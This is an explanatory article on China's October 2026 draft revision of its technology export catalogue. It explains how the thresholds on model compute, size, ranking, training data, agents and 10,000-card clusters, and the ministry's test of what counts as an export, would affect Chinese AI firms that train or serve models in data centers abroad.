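# How China's October 2026 draft export rules affect Chinese AI firms that use data centers abroad

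## Why Chinese AI firms compute abroad and what Beijing proposed

Chinese companies that develop AI models rent or build data centers abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, to train models and run them for customers. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would require licenses to export some of the technology these companies move abroad. Their notice, Announcement No. 48, proposes adding 23 AI technologies to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (the catalogue). The additions are not yet law, but exporters have had to register certain transfers of the listed technologies since the day the notice came out.

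### What training and serving need

Training a model means feeding text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers and, after each batch, changing the numbers slightly so that the network's predictions improve. The final numbers are the model's weights. Anyone who has them can run the model with suitable hardware and fairly standard software. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an account of Chinese AI computing abroad.

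Training a leading model takes thousands or tens of thousands of chips of the same generation, connected by very fast links in one cluster, often for months. One failed chip can halt the run, so engineers save checkpoints at intervals and restart from the latest one after a fault. Each checkpoint contains all the model's weights and the state of the training program. Anyone who copies a late checkpoint therefore gets a model nearly as good as the finished one.

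Serving a model means loading the finished weights onto chips and answering users' requests. It needs no training data, and a company can spread it over many smaller sites.

To train a model abroad, a Chinese firm has to send its data and training program to the foreign machines, where the weights are created. To serve a model from abroad, it has to put the weights on computers outside China (local deployment abroad). It can also keep the weights in China and let foreign customers send requests over the network.

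Ownership of the foreign machines varies as well. Some Chinese firms own and run their overseas data centers or clouds. Others lease compute, renting chips in somebody else's data center and usually working on them remotely. Colocation lies in between. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes it as an arrangement in which the facility provides space, power and cooling for servers that belong to a third party. Governments treat these arrangements differently. US rules long blocked Chinese purchases of advanced chips but left room for leases, and the Chinese draft offers simplified licensing for computing centers that a company built and operates itself.

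### Why firms went abroad

Chinese AI firms compute abroad mainly because of American export controls. In October 2022 the US government barred sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, the leading AI chips of the time. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers, with slower links between chips, but the government barred those too a year after the first ban. A much weaker chip, the H20, stayed on sale until April 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Offshore training has grown steadily since then, the Financial Times reported in November 2025. According to summaries of that report by Techzine and TechSpot, the firms involved include Alibaba and ByteDance, and the locations include Singapore and Malaysia.

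US export controls restricted the sale of chips but largely not their rental. In May 2026, Tan judged the leases perfectly legal under US law, even for chips inside the United States. (A US rule of November 2026 has since changed the legal position. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) presents the rule as an attempt to close this loophole.) According to Huxiu, Chinese firms did their heaviest training on foreign clusters, brought the weights home and served Chinese users from domestic chips.

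China had plenty of data center space, but AI labs with money to spend could not find chips. Local authorities announced more than 500 AI computing centers in 2023 and 2024, and at least 150 were running by the end of 2024, yet machine rooms stood empty. Huxiu attributes this to the centers' hardware, which was mostly older or scattered and could not be joined into one large cluster. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer whose R1 model made Chinese AI famous in early 2025, kept its main training in China anyway. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices to help train R1's successor on Huawei chips, but unstable runs and slow communication between the chips repeatedly delayed the model.

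Chip controls are not the only reason Chinese AI firms compute abroad. Chinese models have gained ground in foreign markets because of their price and improving ability, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report. Huxiu cites a November 2026 survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures in which Chinese models accounted for 89% of American companies' spending on open models. Demand on that scale is a reason to run data centers near customers, so that requests spend less time crossing the network. The time saved is modest for an ordinary chatbot, since the model takes much longer to produce its answer, but it matters more for voice services and for software agents that make hundreds of short calls in a row. Some host governments also want computing on their own soil, and McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover* lists such "sovereign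 digital agendas" among the causes of growth in the region.

Firms chose where to locate largely based on cost. Singapore paused approvals of new data centers from 2019 to 2022. In Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, electricity was roughly half Singapore's price, land was far cheaper, and Chinese-backed operators could deliver a facility in nine to twelve months.

### How much computing is involved

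The growth is clearest in Johor. The computing equipment in its working data centers drew 10 megawatts in 2021 and more than 900 at the end of 2025, according to Huxiu, which names no source for either figure. Their size is at least believable, because the property firm Jones Lang LaSalle put the combined capacity of Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia at nearly 2,000 megawatts in mid-2025. Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026) reports that Johor attracted $35 billion of investment after Singapore's moratorium, and that Malaysia's first community protests against data centers took place there.

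Not all of this serves Chinese companies. Two operators with Chinese roots, DayOne and Bridge Data Centres (the latter now owned by American investors), hold at least 58% of Johor's live capacity by Huxiu's count, and ByteDance is the largest customer of the Chinese-backed operators there. Across East and Southeast Asia outside mainland China, McKinsey attributes 30% of the demand from the largest cloud and platform companies to Chinese firms and 70% to Western ones. But Chinese firms dominate the market for rented chips, according to Garcia Herrero (2026) in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*. In the summer of 2026, Chinese cloud companies and facility operators were still expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia (Caixin Global, 2026).

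Individual contracts show how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad. According to Tan, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech remotely used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and a $1.2 billion deal gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. A ByteDance subsidiary has leased 2,304 B200s in northern Norway since May 2025. Tan considers a cluster the size of INF Tech's big enough to refine a leading model but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. That may be right for the models of 2026, but it would have been wrong not long before, since DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released at the end of 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

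Estimates of the total use "H100-equivalents", which express a chip's peak speed as a multiple of an H100's. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, arrived at a median of 1,026,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese firms can reach remotely, within a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. To simulate the total, Zakaria gave each known foreign cluster a range of possible sizes, added a multiplier for undiscovered clusters, and drew from the ranges at random many times. The biggest variable was a cluster in Johor that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. Huxiu reports that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, expected about one million by the end of 2026, with some 75% of it in Southeast Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, also gives one million for 2026, rising to 2.8 million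 by the end of 2027, though this may well be the Institute for Progress's estimate.

The estimates agree on one million, but that figure is uncertain because the most detailed estimate has a threefold range. The figure also measures the computing firms could access, which is more than they use, and all three estimates predate the US rule of November 2026. Still, even the low end is large compared with Zakaria's total for all computing available to China, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which includes domestic, imported and smuggled chips. A companion piece in ChinaTalk reached almost the same total by adding up Chinese AI workloads.

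Zakaria doubts that Chinese firms can use the remote chips for large training runs, because of network delays. The reports about Alibaba and ByteDance seem to contradict this. Network delays would severely slow a run split across several distant sites, but not a run inside a single cluster in Johor that engineers monitor from Hangzhou.

### The hard drives of March 2025

Before remote work became routine, at least one developer carried its data abroad by hand. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how four engineers from an unnamed company flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The 60 drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model. The company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, or roughly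 2,400 chips if each server held the usual eight.

The engineers flew because they expected an internet transfer to take months. That estimate is reasonable for a slow connection. At a steady 100 megabits per second, 80 terabytes take about 74 days, but at ten times that speed they take about a week. Before the trip, staff in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they knew big changes would be difficult once the data had left the country.

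The company had first used the same data center in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began to audit the final users of their chips more strictly, the data center asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as parent. It also split the drives among the four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs. On an earlier trip, it had put all the drives in one piece of luggage.

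The engineers returned to China with several hundred gigabytes, including the model's weights. These files were valuable and much smaller than the data they had taken out of the country. A rule about technology leaving China affects such a trip differently from a rule about who may use American chips.

It is unclear whether the trip broke any law. Huang and Lin say the layers of intermediaries between the Chinese users and the American chipmakers make violations hard to see. In May 2025 the US government had warned American companies to take steps against customers who use US chips to train Chinese models. Malaysia said it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

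### The catalogue and its place in Chinese law

The catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which may not leave China under any circumstances, and restricted technologies, which may be exported with a license. The restricted list is much longer, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, an English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The official grounds for listing a technology are the same for both lists and include national security, the public interest, public morality, health, the environment and China's treaty obligations. Choosing between the lists is therefore a policy decision that these grounds do little to constrain.

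The legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law and the Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export. Article 20 of the law authorizes the Ministry of Commerce, with other departments, to draw up, adjust and publish the lists.

China's controls on dual-use items are a separate system. They rest mainly on the Export Control Law of 2020 and cover goods, services and technologies that have military as well as civilian uses. CSET counts the two dual-use lists and the catalogue as the three major documents on what China controls. A technology can enter the catalogue with no military use at all: until July 2025 the prohibited list included traditional Chinese building techniques. The revision of that month removed them and added methods for making battery materials and extracting lithium, a sign, in CSET's reading, that China is confident of its world lead in those fields. The catalogue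 also deals in know-how, and the Ministry of Commerce says that products made with the newly listed technologies would stay outside it. (For solar power the draft makes a partial exception and covers some key equipment as well.)

The ministries have used the catalogue to influence a software deal before. In August 2020, the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell the American operations of its video app TikTok, and American companies were bidding. On 28 August, the two ministries added several restricted entries to the catalogue, including one for technology that uses data analysis to push personalized information to users, a fair description of TikTok's recommendation algorithm. ByteDance said within days that it would comply, so it needed a Chinese license to transfer the algorithm to a foreign buyer. The sale did not go through that year. The restricted entry gave the ministries a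 say in the deal without banning it, and they could add a similar entry for large models.

### From the July talks to the October draft

Beijing had been tightening its control over AI companies for months before the draft rules. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered the American company Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In early June the government issued new rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data.

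On 8 July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, described meetings that the Ministry of Commerce had led over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. Participants discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open, including models not yet released. One source said officials also talked about treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offense and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. The scope was still undecided, and two sources thought the limits might apply only to future models.

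The October draft is narrower than those discussions. It would let foreign customers use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and it excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Announcement No. 48 also does not cover start-up funding or penalties for theft. Lobbying by the companies may explain some of the difference. The ministry says it listened to the main companies before publishing the draft, but it does not name them, and there is no public record of what they asked for.

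The full notice, published by Xinhua as *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), covers 40 technologies, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, software agents, computing clusters and information processing, and several include technical thresholds. The ministry's question-and-answer statement of the same day, published by Xinhua as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), divides the 40 into 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code and restrict exports of AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities.

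The ministry calls the revision routine and says it is aimed at no particular country. It says the AI entries are mainly meant to keep dangerous technology from spreading or escaping control, such as malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, defense industry or government systems. It also says that it wants to encourage open-source release and international cooperation, and that the great majority of AI technologies would remain free to export. The worry about cyberattacks looks genuine, since two of the sources in The Straits Times said Chinese authorities were deeply concerned about Mythos, a model by the American company Anthropic with strong hacking abilities, and about Washington using it against China. The claim that the revision is routine is harder to accept after the summer's talks, and AsiaOne describes the draft as Beijing's latest move to limit transfers of tools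 it considers vital to its competition with Washington.

The public could comment on the scope, technical thresholds and licensing terms until 15 November 2026. As of 6 December 2026, no final or amended catalogue had been reported, and Announcement No. 48 sets no date for one. Interim registration continues until the revised catalogue takes effect.

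## Which models and computing technologies the draft would restrict

The draft's technical limits are in Annex 1 of Announcement No. 48, which lists each technology under a code. Codes for prohibited technologies end in J (from *jinzhi*), and codes for restricted ones end in X (from *xianzhi*). The main entry for most AI firms with computers abroad is 266504X, which covers the largest and most capable models. Other entries cover models trained on protected data, the technology of very large clusters, and agents (programs in which a model plans a task and carries it out with software tools). The annex also restricts advanced chip design, which matters mainly to chip companies.

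### The tests for large models

Item 266504X restricts a model that meets any one of three tests. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an item-by-item reading of the annex, gives them as follows:

- **Compute:** the developer used at least 10^26 FLOPs (arithmetic operations) to train the model.
- **Size:** the model has at least 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights).
- **Ranking:** the model is at a "globally leading" level, which a note in the annex defines as a global top-10 place on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

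Besides the finished weights, the item covers key checkpoints, source code, the model's architecture, and know-how for training and inference (running the finished model), according to summaries of the annex. If the draft did not restrict checkpoints, a company could stop a training run in China shortly before it finished, copy the nearly complete model to a foreign cluster and complete the training there. Restricting source code would affect even a firm that does all its training abroad, because its training program has to reach the foreign machines before any weights exist.

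A firm learns at different times whether a model meets each of the three tests. Designers choose the number of parameters before training, so they know from the start whether the source code they are sending abroad is for a 2-trillion-parameter model. Operations add up over weeks or months, and a run may cross 10^26 when it is already well under way on a foreign cluster. A public ranking normally comes only after release. It is unclear how officials would treat source code that left China before its model met one of the tests.

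### How much computing 10^26 operations is

Developers rarely publish their training compute, but outsiders can estimate it with a simple formula:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the computer performs two operations per weight in use: a multiplication and an addition to a running sum. Calculating how each weight should change takes about four more. Most large Chinese models are "mixtures of experts", in which a small part of the network handles any given token. Only active parameters count because the idle ones take up memory but need almost no arithmetic.

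For a hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOPs, less than a tenth of the 10^26 limit. To reach the limit, its developer would need about 333 trillion tokens, or about 556 billion active parameters with the same data. For DeepSeek's V3, which had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, about a thirtieth of the limit.

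ChinaTalk estimates that no Chinese model released so far passes the compute test. That is plausible even for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. If K3 used 5% of them for each token (an assumption, but close to V3's share), Moonshot would have had to train it on about 119 trillion tokens to reach the limit.

Some Chinese firms, however, have access to enough hardware to cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run, so 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach 10^26. The 2,304 B200 chips that ByteDance's subsidiary leases in Norway, each a little more than twice as fast as an H100, would take about a year and a half. Tencent's 15,000 rented B200s could do it in about three months if it used them all for one run. Training at 8-bit precision, which DeepSeek used for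 much of V3, can shorten these times.

The formula also leaves out some of the computing used to develop a model. After the main training, developers now spend a lot of computing on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program or another model grades the results. They may also use computing to run other models that produce training data, and on training runs that fail. It is unclear from accounts of the annex whether any of this counts toward the total. The answer hardly matters for a model at 9 × 10^24, but a firm would need to know it for a model at 8 × 10^25.

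The US government had already used the same threshold in its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Trump administration withdrew the framework that May. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, correctly points out that the American framework, unlike the Chinese draft, treated countries differently. The American rule was also less restrictive for open models. It exempted published weights no matter when the developer published them, whereas the Chinese draft exempts only technology that is already public.

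### Which current models are large enough

Which models exceed the size limit depends heavily on whether "parameters" means all of a model's parameters or only the active ones. Accounts of the annex, including *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) from the Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网), say the limit applies to models above 2 trillion parameters without specifying which count is used.

The ministries almost certainly mean total parameters, the figure companies usually give for a model's size. Counting only active parameters would also make the size test nearly redundant, because any serious training run for a model with 2 trillion of them would already be restricted on compute. Such a model would reach the compute threshold after about 8.3 trillion training tokens, little more than half the number DeepSeek used for V3.

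*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Guangzhou magazine South Reviews, applies the test to four models and also uses total parameters. The ministries have not named any models, so the results below are unofficial interpretations of the draft.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Are the weights public? | Likely position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | Yes | Above the size limit, but the public version is excluded |
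| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | More than 2 trillion | Yes, in an open version | Above the size limit, but the open version is excluded |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Baidu | More than 2 trillion | No | Restricted |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | Yes | Below the size limit but in the top 10; the public version is excluded |

Reports put Qwen3.8 at either 2.4 trillion or 3.5 trillion parameters, both above the limit. The higher figure comes from *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体). The article also wrongly attributes Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI, so its numbers need some caution.

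ERNIE 5.0 is the clearest example of a model the draft would restrict. Once the revised catalogue takes effect, Baidu would need a license to put the model's weights on computers abroad, though foreign customers could still use it over the network. ByteDance may soon be in the same position. TMTPost (钛媒体) reported in August 2026 that the company was developing a model with several trillion parameters. If that is right and ByteDance keeps the weights private, it would need a license to install its best model in Johor's Chinese-backed data centers, where it is the largest customer.

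### What the public-domain exclusion covers

The draft excludes technology in the public domain, so it would not restrict Kimi K3, whose weights are already on the internet. Requiring a license for such models would achieve little, since anyone abroad can download the files.

"Public domain" here seems to mean publicly available rather than free of copyright. South Reviews treats DeepSeek-V4-Pro as excluded because DeepSeek posted the complete weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, copy and change the model while DeepSeek keeps the copyright. The official text of the two ministries' Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), does not define open source, so there is some doubt about whether the exclusion also covers models that other developers publish with conditions on commercial use.

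The exclusion covers only what is public. An open release typically consists of the weights, the code needed to run them and a technical report, while the training program, the intermediate checkpoints and many details of the method stay private. Moonshot could therefore install the public version of K3 in Malaysia without a license, but the exclusion would not cover K3's unpublished training code, and K3 is above the size limit.

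Companies that build on other firms' open models could run into the same problem. Suppose a Chinese company downloads K3 in China and trains it further on its own customer-service records. The result is a new, unpublished set of 2.8 trillion weights. Read literally, the draft would restrict the export of this version even though the original can be exported freely. The ministries may not intend that, but the exclusion has no provision for modified copies.

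The draft's effect also depends on whether a developer publishes a model before or after moving it abroad. A new open release above one of the limits would count as an export, though 财新网 notes that it would qualify for an automatic license. Once the weights are public, the developer should be able to copy them freely to any foreign data center. If it copies them to its foreign servers before launch day, it would be moving a model that is not yet public.

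### A ranking that changes after deployment

The ranking test can restrict a model of any size, and firms will find it the hardest to apply. Its note refers to "mainstream public evaluations", but accounts of the annex name none. Rankings differ widely. LMArena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, while other tables average exam results in mathematics, science and programming. A model might be sixth in programming and twenty-fifth overall. Some tables list versions of the same model separately, so a single American company could fill three of the top ten places and push a Chinese competitor out. South Reviews places DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the global top 10 without saying which ranking it used.

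The test also depends on when the export takes place. For example, a Chinese firm could install a closed model with 1 trillion parameters in Johor without a license if the model ranked fourteenth and was below the limits for size and compute. If a new evaluation ranked the model ninth two months later, the copy in Johor could presumably stay, because the test applies at the time of export. But the firm would need a license to send the same weights from China to a second site in Indonesia, or to send Johor an improved version that also ranked in the top 10. If competitors then released better models and the firm's model fell to twelfth, the firm would no longer need a license to export it.

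Firms that update their models every few weeks would therefore have to check the rankings before each transfer. They would also need to record the results, since the rankings may change before an official asks about them.

A new model has no public ranking before release. On a literal reading, a firm could send a closed model abroad the week before launch without meeting the ranking test, even if everyone expected it to enter the top 10. Officials would probably dislike that reading, since the talks with companies in the summer of 2026 also covered unreleased models. But the alternative would be to rely on the developer's own test results, which are not public evaluations.

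The ranking test has the advantage for the regulator of keeping pace with the technology. A top 10 always has ten places, whereas a limit of 2 trillion parameters will cover more and more models as they grow. To deal with aging limits, the Ministry of Commerce has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue promptly when they are no longer advanced, according to its statement reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

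Officials kept adjusting the AI entries during drafting to follow developments in the industry, according to Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in the discussions. They told Yuyuan Tantian that the published draft reflected many of the companies' suggestions, and that they now wanted clearer operating guidance. Yuyuan Tantian argues that numerical limits spare companies from guessing what regulators want. That is fair for the size test, at least if size means total parameters, but overstated for a ranking based on unnamed evaluations.

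### Models trained on protected data

Even a small, unranked model can fall under the draft because of its training data. Item 266501J would prohibit the export of large models trained on China's core data and used to provide services. The draft would restrict models trained on important data, which could be exported with a license. Yuyuan Tantian stresses that both rules apply regardless of parameter count.

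The terms "core data" and "important data" come from China's Data Security Law of 2021. Core data bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. Important data is a broader and less strictly protected class. Regulations in force since January 2025 define it as data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or misused it. The data must also come from particular fields, groups or regions, or have a particular precision and scale. Chinese rules for the car industry, for example, classify data on the movement of people and vehicles around military sites as important.

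Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the prohibited models as ones trained with "national key sensitive data". This translation could suggest any sensitive information, but the Chinese text uses a narrower legal category.

A general chatbot trained mostly on public web pages and books is unlikely to contain much core data. The risk is greater for a firm that trains models for a ministry, a power grid or a state bank and then wants to reuse them abroad. Important data is harder to identify, because the definition depends on possible harm and government departments draw up detailed lists for their own sectors. Under China's 2024 rules on sending data abroad, a company need not treat data as important for the required security assessment unless the authorities have notified the company or publicly designated the data as important.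 Using the same approach for the catalogue would be sensible, but the ministries have not said that they will.

The restriction on important data reportedly has a 0.1% exception, apparently for models in which such data is a tiny share of the training material. If officials measured that share in tokens, a model could be trained on 30 trillion tokens that included up to 30 billion tokens of important data. Measuring by files or storage space would give a different result, especially for a model trained on video. The exception would help a developer that finds a few sensitive records in an enormous collection. It would be less useful to a developer that further trains a finished model on specialized hospital or mapping data, if officials looked only at that last stage.

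The prohibition on models trained on core data may extend further than the restrictions do. According to Xinhua's report of the ministry's answers, the controls do not cover access through apps, websites and programming interfaces when a company uses a restricted large model. The ministry gave no such assurance for prohibited models, so a firm with a model trained on core data cannot assume that it may keep the weights in China and sell access abroad.

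Firms that train models abroad already need a government security assessment before they export important data, so other laws affect them before the catalogue does. A company that has followed those rules should know whether its foreign training set contains important data. If it exported such data without an assessment, it would have broken the existing rules, and the finished model could also be restricted.

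### Agents

Item 266505X restricts the technology of advanced agents. A company may have to consider it even when the underlying model is small or public, because the item concerns the software that plans the work, coordinates several agents or chooses the tools. According to South Reviews, meeting the requirements for any one of these functions is enough:

| Function | Proposed limits |
|---|---|
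| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the individual steps |
| Cooperation | Runs at least 60 agents at once, takes no more than twice as long as a single agent, and reaches at least 85% consistency |
| Tool use | Supports at least 200 outside tools, chooses the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when combining three or more |

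An agent's results against these limits depend on the tasks used to test it. For example, it might choose the right tool 95% of the time for office work but 70% of the time for laboratory software. The planning limit could also restrict an agent that fails about seven out of eight 20-step tasks. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others and with no retries, the agent completes all 20 steps only about 12% of the time (0.9^20).

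South Reviews thinks that productivity agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could fall under the item if the companies transferred them abroad or installed them on foreign computers. The item separately covers agents that make fast decisions in changing situations if they either plan at least 20 steps deep or run at least 10 agents at once, control at least 10 units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds, and beat 90% of people on standard game benchmarks. These conditions suggest military uses, but South Reviews points out that the decision software behind AI players in strategy games could also meet them.

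An agent that reaches the limits of item 266505X is a prohibited technology if its special or main use is in critical information infrastructure, defense or core government work. The prohibition is unlikely to affect a Chinese company that sells an office assistant to customers in Jakarta. The restriction may affect it, because the company might have to put its planning software in a nearby foreign data center along with the model to make the service faster.

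### Clusters of more than 10,000 cards

Item 266507X restricts technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards, the boards that carry AI chips. South Reviews lists high-speed links, fault tolerance in distributed training, scheduling of communication, and methods for combining different kinds of chips. All of these help keep many chips working on one model. Even if each card failed only once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have five or six failures a day, so the software has to recover quickly. Scheduling matters because the chips constantly exchange results and can't train while they wait for data.

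The draft would most clearly affect companies that build data centers for foreign customers. As South Reviews interprets it, a Chinese firm would need a license to export the complete hardware and software plan for a 10,000-card center to Southeast Asia or the Middle East. The firm would also need a license to transfer the source code or copyright of its cluster management software to a foreign party. Finished servers and network switches would not need a license under the catalogue because they count as products.

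A Chinese firm that rents computing abroad may still export its own software, even if it rents Nvidia chips with Nvidia's own links and most of the cluster technology is American and was never in China. Large Chinese developers have written much of the software they use to recover from faults and schedule communication, and they load it onto the rented machines with the training program. In 2024, ByteDance engineers published a paper on MegaScale, their system for training on more than 10,000 chips, with results from a cluster of 12,288. The public-domain exclusion should cover the methods in the paper, but it would not cover code that ByteDance has not released.

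The limit is on the number of cards in a cluster, regardless of their speed. A cluster of 12,000 older H800s would exceed it, but a considerably more powerful cluster of 9,000 B200s would not. Of the foreign leases with known sizes, only Tencent's would exceed the limit, and only if its chips formed one cluster.

It is less clear whether the limit refers to the cluster at the destination or to the clusters the technology can support. Yuyuan Tantian describes the listed links as technology "for" large-scale computing clusters, which suggests that the limit depends on what the technology was designed for. If so, software that ByteDance wrote for 12,288 chips would need a license even if the company sent it to its much smaller site in Norway.

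## When using a data center abroad counts as an export

Companies need a license for a restricted technology only if they export it. Chinese AI firms with computers abroad often copy a model to a foreign data center, keep control of the copy and charge customers for its answers, which hardly looks like exporting. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce briefly explained which activities it would count as exports under the revised catalogue. Its explanation is clear about models that run in China and models that foreign customers install. It is much less clear about models that run in a foreign data center and that customers can use only over the network, and it does not cover training runs.

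### The ministry's test

In a question-and-answer statement that Xinhua published, the ministry wrote that the core issue is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Deploying a restricted technology locally abroad therefore counts as an export. API calls, apps and websites, software as a service, and lightweight deployment on a user's device do not count as exports, even if the company uses a restricted model. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's program send a request to the model and get the answer back. Software as a service is a finished program, such as an office assistant, that runs on the supplier's computers while customers use it in a browser.

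Whether a transfer counts as an export depends on where the technology goes, regardless of who owns it or whether anyone pays for it. If a firm copies restricted weights to its own servers in Malaysia, the ministry treats this as an export, even though the firm has sold nothing and still holds every copy. This follows from the ministry's offer of simplified licenses for deployment on a company's "own cloud" abroad, which would be unnecessary if such deployment were not an export.

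The ministry evidently rejects the argument that a company isn't exporting technology when it copies files to itself abroad. Companies could otherwise have based that argument on the Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export, which define an export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. The examples in the regulations include patent sales, patent licenses, the transfer of technical secrets, and technical services, and a lawyer could say that copying files within a company is none of these.

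China's dual-use controls define exports more broadly than the ministry's test for AI does. Under the Export Control Law, they also apply when a Chinese company provides a controlled item to a foreign person or organization, even if the item never leaves China. The AI test doesn't cover transfers within China, so if a foreign researcher reads restricted source code in a Beijing laboratory, no export occurs until the researcher takes a copy (or perhaps the knowledge) out of the country.

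All of this guidance concerns a draft. The main text of Announcement No. 48 mentions neither APIs nor local deployment, and the ministries could still change the distinction between them in the final catalogue.

Past practice is only weak evidence of whether running a large model abroad counts as an export. The catalogue has restricted some AI technology since August 2020, including "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology" and personalized recommendation technology, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. TikTok kept recommending videos from servers outside China after the 2020 revision. The public dispute was about selling the algorithm, and there is no public record of ByteDance needing a license to run it abroad. The ministries may not have regarded hosting as an export, but they may instead have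 ignored copies that were already abroad or dealt with the matter privately.

### Selling API access from a foreign data center

Suppose Baidu copies ERNIE 5.0, a closed model above the draft's size limit, to a data center in Johor. Customers in Malaysia and Indonesia send requests to the Johor machines and receive answers, but never the weights. The draft doesn't cover these API calls, but it does cover deploying a restricted model abroad, which Baidu has done by copying ERNIE 5.0 to Johor.

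One way to reconcile the two statements is to classify the whole arrangement by what customers receive. If they receive only answers, it is an API service and Baidu needs no license, wherever the machines are. The other way is to treat copying the weights to Johor and answering requests afterward as separate acts. Under that reading, Baidu needs a license to copy the weights because that is an export, but answering requests is not a further export.

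The first reading has some support in the ministry's wording. The ministry did not limit the exemption to models that run in China, though it could easily have done so. It also exempted lightweight deployment on a device, which can put a model on a foreign user's device outside China. Since the exemptions include a case in which a model crosses the border, they could be a list of business models that the ministry considers harmless.

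But the second reading fits the ministry's answer as a whole better. The answer begins with the movement of technology from inside China to outside, which includes copying weights from Hangzhou or Beijing to Johor. The "own cloud" provision also supports this reading. Companies run clouds mainly to serve customers over a network, so if every API service were exempt regardless of location, a firm would rarely need the simplified license that the ministry offers for these facilities. The license could be meant for other uses of the cloud, such as research or private copies for particular customers, but then the provision would cover very little.

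The rule's purpose, to keep technology from spreading, also supports the second reading. Someone who breaks into a server in Johor, or a host government that seizes it, can obtain the model's weights even if the owner has only sold API access. If the API is served from China, outsiders can collect the model's answers and perhaps train an imitation on them, but there are no weights abroad to copy.

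Public commentary has not dealt directly with this case, so it is only possible to say which reading each commentator's remarks fit better:

- Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster, is closer to the first reading. It answers the question of whether API calls, apps and software services count as exports with a flat no, and adds that AI companies can carry on with their commercial business as before. It says nothing about where the servers are.
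- *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, is closer to the second. It contrasts using a model through an online service with "deploying it on servers overseas", and says that Beijing wants more oversight of the latter.
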